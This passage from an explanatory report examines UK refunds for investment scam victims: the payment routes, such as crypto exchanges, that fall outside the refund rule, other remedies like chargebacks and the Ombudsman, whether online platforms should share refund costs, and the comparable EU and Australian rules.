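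There is no sign so far that customers have become careless. Banks rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. But these low rates may partly reflect how hard it is to prove gross negligence. Banks told Frontier that they found the exception hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

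A survey from January 2025 is more persuasive. Only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so it can't have made most people less careful. Awareness may have grown since then, so the rule could still have that effect. The same survey found that only half of APP fraud victims tried to get their money back.

Banks also worry that people will invent scams to get refunds. They rejected claims worth 0.5% of the total for this reason, although a few told Frontier they suspected more cases than they could prove.

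The fear that refunds make customers careless seems exaggerated for investment fraud. A victim who thinks they are buying oil at a good price doesn't expect to need a refund, and would probably not send the money if they did.

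## Losses that refunds miss, and who should pay

The refund rule applies only to Faster Payments and CHAPS transfers that reach somebody else's UK account. Fraudsters can steer a victim towards other ways of paying, and a victim who believes in the investment has no reason to care which one they use. The money can leave the scheme in several ways:

- The victim moves money to their own account at a crypto exchange, a business that swaps pounds for cryptocurrency, and sends the crypto on to the fraudster.
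- The victim already owns crypto and sends it directly.
- The victim makes an international transfer, perhaps because the adviser claims to work in Munich.
- The victim pays by card, as Kate did with her first £200.

### The same £28,188 through an exchange

Suppose a fake adviser persuades someone to invest £28,188, the FCA's average loss, through a genuine crypto exchange.

1. The victim opens an account at the exchange in their own name, often with the adviser helping over the phone.
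2. The victim sends £28,188 from their bank by Faster Payment. The money is now in an account they control, and nobody has stolen anything yet.
3. The victim buys crypto with it. The exchange takes a fee and delivers what the victim ordered.
4. The adviser supplies a wallet address, which works a little like an account number, and says it belongs to the trading platform. The victim sends the crypto there, and the fraudster has it.

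The theft happens at step 4, but crypto doesn't travel through Faster Payments or CHAPS, so the refund rule doesn't cover that step. Step 2 did use Faster Payments, but the victim was paying into their own account, so they get no refund under the rule for that step either. If the victim had sent the money straight to the fraudster's UK bank account, they would have got back at least £28,088.

An exception may apply if the fraudster opened the exchange account in the victim's name and kept the password. The victim could then argue that they never controlled the account. A bank would probably dispute that claim if the victim had ever logged in.

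| How the victim pays £28,188 | Refund under the scheme | Best remaining option |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer to the fraudster's UK account | £28,088 or £28,188 | – |
| Own exchange account, then crypto | £0 | Complaint that the bank should have stepped in |
| Crypto the victim already owned | £0 | Very little |
| International transfer | £0 | Attempt to recall the money, then a complaint about the bank |
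| Card payment to the scam site | £0 | Chargeback, or section 75 for a credit card |

### How much money takes each route

UK Finance breaks down APP fraud losses by type of scam and by type of payment, but not by both together. The payment figures therefore include fake shops and romance scams as well as investment scams.

| Type of payment | APP losses in 2025 | Share of losses | Can the refund rule apply? |
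|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | £460.9m | 80% | Yes |
| International | £69.6m | 12% | No |
| Bacs (a slower system, often used for wages) | £19.1m | 3% | No |
| CHAPS | £17.6m | 3% | Yes |
| Between accounts at the same bank | £9.2m | 2% | No |

About £98 million, or 17% of the total, was sent using types of payment that the rule doesn't cover. Victims of investment scams didn't get back £115 million in 2025, so even if all of the £98 million was investment fraud, at least £17 million of their unrefunded money must have gone through Faster Payments or CHAPS. Some of those payments will have been too old for the rule or above its limit.

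Business customers' losses account for little of the shortfall in refunds. They made up only £17.6 million of the investment scam losses, and banks returned 49% of personal customers' losses, barely more than the 48% they returned across all customers.

The number of fraudulent international payments doubled in 2025 to 12,312, the fastest growth among the larger payment routes. They averaged about £5,650, compared with about £950 for a fraudulent Faster Payment. Large payments abroad are consistent with investment fraud, but they could also result from invoice fraud.

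Money sent through the victim's own account at a crypto exchange is probably the biggest gap and is the hardest to measure. UK Finance defines authorised push payment (APP) fraud as a payment to a fraudster, which doesn't obviously include a transfer to the victim's own account. The Payment Systems Regulator notes that its data cover only Faster Payments within the UK, and that some other research covers more, such as crypto scams.

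The gap of about £658 million between the police and UK Finance totals for investment fraud losses in 2025 gives a rough idea of how much people may have lost through crypto exchanges. If half of it went through exchanges, that would be about £329 million, more than all the investment fraud losses UK Finance counted. The real share could be much lower, because crypto is only one possible reason for the gap. Banks can usually tell when a customer pays an exchange, so they could publish a far better estimate.

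### Getting money back from a card company

Chargeback is a procedure under the card networks' rules, not a legal right, and it covers debit and credit cards. The victim's bank asks the merchant's bank to return the money, and the merchant can contest the request. Victims usually have about 120 days to claim, but many investment scams last longer.

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives credit card customers a stronger claim. If a seller misrepresents something or breaks the contract, the card company is jointly responsible, provided the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Kate's £200 is above the minimum, and Daniel's assurance that KnightPips was regulated looks like a misrepresentation.

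The card company could still raise two technical arguments against her. It might say that money paid into a trading account isn't the price of anything. If the name on her statement wasn't KnightPips, it might also say that she paid another business, which matters because section 75 depends on a link between the card company and the seller who misled her.

Neither remedy helps much when a victim uses a card to buy crypto from a genuine exchange, because the exchange supplied the crypto before the fraud took place.

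### Complaining to the Ombudsman

For someone who paid through an exchange, the Financial Ombudsman Service is usually the best chance of compensation. The complaint would normally be about the bank's conduct, but some exchanges hold customers' pounds through an authorised payment firm, and the customer may be able to complain about that firm.

The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, so it can order a bank to pay compensation even when the refund rule doesn't apply. In published decisions on these scams, ombudsmen typically consider whether the payments looked unusual enough for the bank to step in, and whether doing so would have stopped the fraud. If there were obvious warning signs, they often make the customer bear part of the loss, commonly half.

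Suppose the victim sent the £28,188 to the exchange in four payments, of £500, £2,688, £10,000 and £15,000. The Ombudsman might find nothing odd about the first two but decide that the bank should have phoned before the third. If a call would have ended the scam, the bank's failure to make it cost the victim the last two payments, £25,000 in total. If the Ombudsman then deducted 50% for the victim's own carelessness, the award would be £12,500.

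A bank can defend itself by arguing that the customer would have paid anyway. That argument is stronger if the customer followed the scammer's instructions to lie about an earlier payment, and weaker for someone like Kate, who had doubts and rang her bank herself.

The service is free, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. Customers normally have six months from the bank's final answer to complain to the service. The maximum award was £445,000 for complaints made in the year from April 2025 about recent events, and it normally rises with inflation each April. Very few investment scam victims will reach that limit, and most will have more trouble showing that the bank should have noticed the scam.

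### Why suing rarely helps

The Supreme Court made claims against banks much harder in *Philipp v Barclays* in July 2023. A fraudster had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that Barclays should have protected her from her own instructions. The court disagreed, because a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's clear instructions promptly.

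The judges left open a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow to try to recover the money once it knew about the fraud. They also said that regulators, the government and Parliament should decide who bears losses like these. The refund rule has since settled that question for many UK transfers, but it wouldn't have covered Philipp's transfers, which went abroad.

Victims can also sue fraudsters they can't identify, as "persons unknown", and ask the court to freeze crypto or order an exchange to reveal who holds it. The legal and tracing costs could easily exceed £28,188, and the evidence may still not prove the claim. In 2024 the High Court dismissed Fabrizio D'Aloia's claim against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, because he couldn't prove that his stolen crypto had reached it.

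The Financial Services Compensation Scheme is even less likely to help, because it covers only authorised firms that have failed, and KnightPips was never authorised. Victims of a clone firm dealt with an impostor, and the real firm usually hasn't failed. The scheme might pay if an authorised advice firm recommended a fraudulent investment and then failed, but the adviser in a deepfake scam is normally also fake.

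### What the banks want

The rule splits the cost of a refund between two banks, and the platform that showed the victim the advert pays none of it. UK Finance objects that banks are the only sector required to refund customers while others "continue to profit from fraudulent activity on their platforms". Any fines under the Online Safety Act wouldn't compensate victims or banks.

The two-thirds of APP fraud cases that begin online account for only 32% of losses, because many are purchase scams involving small sums. The 17% of cases that begin with phone calls or text messages account for 28% of losses.

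The figures are based on what victims told their banks, and UK Finance doesn't check individual cases. They also cover all APP fraud, and the share for investment fraud could be much higher. UK Finance says fraudulent adverts and social media posts are driving investment scams, but it publishes no percentage for them.

The industry wants several things from the government and Ofcom:

- Technology and telecoms companies should contribute money as well as intelligence about fraud.
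- Online marketplaces should have to verify sellers and offer secure ways to pay.
- Ofcom should quickly introduce tougher duties to prevent fraud, with the strictest for the largest platforms.

The marketplace proposal would mostly help people buying phones and concert tickets. The financial contribution would matter more for investment fraud, but UK Finance doesn't say how large it should be. Banks returned £354.3 million to APP fraud victims in 2025. If online platforms had covered 32% of that, matching their share of losses, they would have paid about £113 million, or roughly 0.3% of what advertisers spent on UK digital advertising that year.

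The banks have some support from consumer groups. Their demands are similar to those in a joint letter that UK Finance and Which? sent to the government in 2025. Seers reported for Reuters that figures published in June, which showed a sharp rise in losses, had renewed calls for action against platforms such as Meta.

### Should platforms pay?

The argument about incentives favours the banks. Suppose a platform earns £500 from an advert that costs one victim £28,188. At present the platform can ignore that loss. If it had a one-in-ten chance of having to cover the loss, its expected cost would be about £2,800, and it would expect to lose money by running the advert.

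The refund rule suggests this can work, since the banks that had received the most fraud generally improved the most once they had to share the cost of refunds.

Meta says advertisers are responsible. Platforms can also point out that people rarely lose money directly through an advert. After seeing one, Kate spoke to two salesmen, opened an account and approved the payments through her bank. The platform sees almost none of this, whereas the bank sees each payment before sending it.

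If banks could pass the whole cost on to platforms, they would have less reason to question a suspicious transfer. This is a good reason not to make platforms pay for everything, but a weak one for letting them pay nothing, particularly when the FCA had already reported the advertiser to them.

A bigger difficulty is proving which advert the victim saw, often months later and after the fraudster has deleted it. In UK Finance's data, cases of unknown origin accounted for 4% of losses in 2022 and 24% in 2025. A simple levy on platforms would avoid case-by-case arguments, but a platform with excellent checks might pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

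Opponents of refunds also worry that they make customers careless. That is an argument about whether to refund victims, not about who should fund the refunds, because a customer who gets a £28,088 refund has the same reason to be careful whether two banks pay all of it or Facebook pays a share.

Sharing information costs less than sharing the bill for refunds and faces less opposition. UK Finance says that sharing intelligence improved the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30% in a test with one major platform, but it doesn't name the platform or say how many adverts were involved. Such schemes can help, but if they are voluntary, platforms still decide how much revenue to give up.

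### The government's position

The government has so far chosen prevention and data sharing over making platforms pay. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, the anti-fraud companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say the government's Fraud Strategy for 2026 to 2029 treats fraud as a national priority that no single organisation can deal with alone. UK Finance called the strategy an important step, but in June was still asking ministers to turn it into "enforceable obligations" for the sectors where fraud starts.

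Ministers took the same approach in December 2026, when they backed Ofcom's draft codes and praised the results of data sharing. Industry and government are also setting up an Online Crime Centre to share information between sectors. None of these measures would refund victims or reimburse banks.

### How the EU would make platforms pay

The EU and Australia have both gone further than Britain, but neither system was fully in operation in early December 2026.

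| | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | No duty on platforms to fund refunds | Awaiting Parliament's final vote | Law passed, most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
| Whom the platform would pay | – | The bank or payment firm | The victim |
| What the claimant must prove | – | It refunded the customer, and the platform was told about the content but didn't remove it | The platform failed to take reasonable steps, causing the loss |
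| Refund from the bank for a fake adviser | Usually, for covered payments | Not required by the main refund rule | Depends on the bank's conduct |

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is close to becoming law. The EU's 27 governments approved the text unanimously on 29 October, according to the Council voting results cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December and the final vote is listed for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). It will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which probably means late 2028.

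The regulation gives payment firms a right to recover losses from companies that host illegal content if that content leads to a fraudulent payment, according to the law firm Freshfields. Linklaters says the payment firm must have refunded the customer, and the platform must have known about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rule doesn't give the victim a claim against the platform.

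The first condition greatly limits the rule's use against investment scams. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), Article 59 requires a bank to refund a customer only if the fraudster pretended to be that bank. As The Portugal Brief points out, it doesn't cover a stranger who poses as an investment adviser. Kate's bank wouldn't have had to refund her under Article 59, so it would have had nothing to recover from Instagram.

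A payment firm that fails to put proper fraud prevention in place will have to cover its customers' losses, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. If a bank refunded an investment scam victim on that basis, it might also be able to pursue the platform. But the platform would surely point out that the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

The EU deliberately kept its refund right narrow. The Council's text says that refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very costly, and might make customers less vigilant. So far, there is little evidence from Britain that refunds make customers less careful.

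The second condition, that the platform knew about the content, would create problems even when the victim has been refunded. Suppose a fake video appears on Monday and someone pays £28,188 on Wednesday. Their bank learns of the fraud a month later and reports the video without undue delay, as the regulation requires. If the platform then removes it, the bank probably can't recover anything for that victim, because nobody had told the platform in time. The bank would have a much better claim for a later victim if the video stayed up.

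AI makes this condition easier for fraudsters to exploit, because a report identifies a particular piece of content, while software can produce a hundred versions of the same pitch. Courts may have to decide whether a platform that knew about one version should have removed the others.

The regulation may do more against investment scams through its advertising rules. Article 59b makes very large platforms and search engines ask financial advertisers for proof of authorisation and refuse those who don't provide it. Platforms must also make their best efforts to check the proof, for example against official registers, if automated tools can do this proportionately.

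The EU approach resembles Ofcom's proposed financial services verification and has a similar weakness. Under the EU text, platforms have no general duty to monitor what advertisers offer, so a fraudster who doesn't admit to selling an investment may still be able to advertise.

### How Australia would make platforms pay

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework focuses on whether each company took the "reasonable steps" required to stop the scam, according to *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Companies that didn't can be fined, and victims can sue them for damages, according to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

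Parliament passed the framework in 2025, but it needed further rules to operate. The legal instrument naming banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms as the first regulated sectors took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Companies had to join an approved complaints scheme from 1 September, and most of the other duties are due to start on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The government published detailed draft codes for each sector for consultation in May.

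Reuters tested Meta's advert checks in Australia before the duties under Australian law applied. Meta did better there than in Britain, and if the law is the reason, the company was responding only to the prospect of fines.

In Australia, a victim who lost £28,188 would have to show that a company hadn't taken reasonable steps and that this caused the loss. Against a platform, they might show that it ran an advert promising 10% a week without checking for a licence. They shouldn't need to prove that anyone had reported that advert, so the test is better suited than the EU's to scams that constantly change their wording.

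The payment route should also matter less. Sending the money through an exchange rules out a refund under the British rule, but it wouldn't automatically rule out this claim, which depends on what the bank or platform did. But the victim has to prove fault, unlike a British victim who pays a fraudster's UK account directly.

Few people could easily prove what checks a platform had in place on a given day, so much depends on the complaints system. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the country's financial ombudsman, is preparing to hear these cases from March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). It has also made an agreement with the telecoms ombudsman that could affect how sectors share responsibility for a loss (Libatique, 2026, *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*).

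The Australian government has proposed automatic refunds, without a full investigation, for victims who can verify a loss below A$3,000 (roughly £1,500). That would cover Kate's £200 but not the £17,000 she tried to send.

Crypto exchanges aren't among the first sectors the framework regulates. The *DECA SPF Submission* (2026), from the industry group Digital Economy Council of Australia, argues that the government shouldn't extend the framework to crypto businesses without a separate consultation and a cost-benefit analysis. It also raises the concern that the draft duties on banks would entrench "debanking", in which banks refuse to serve crypto companies. Those are reasonable concerns for honest exchanges, but an exchange is often the last business that could stop the money before it reaches the fraudster's wallet.
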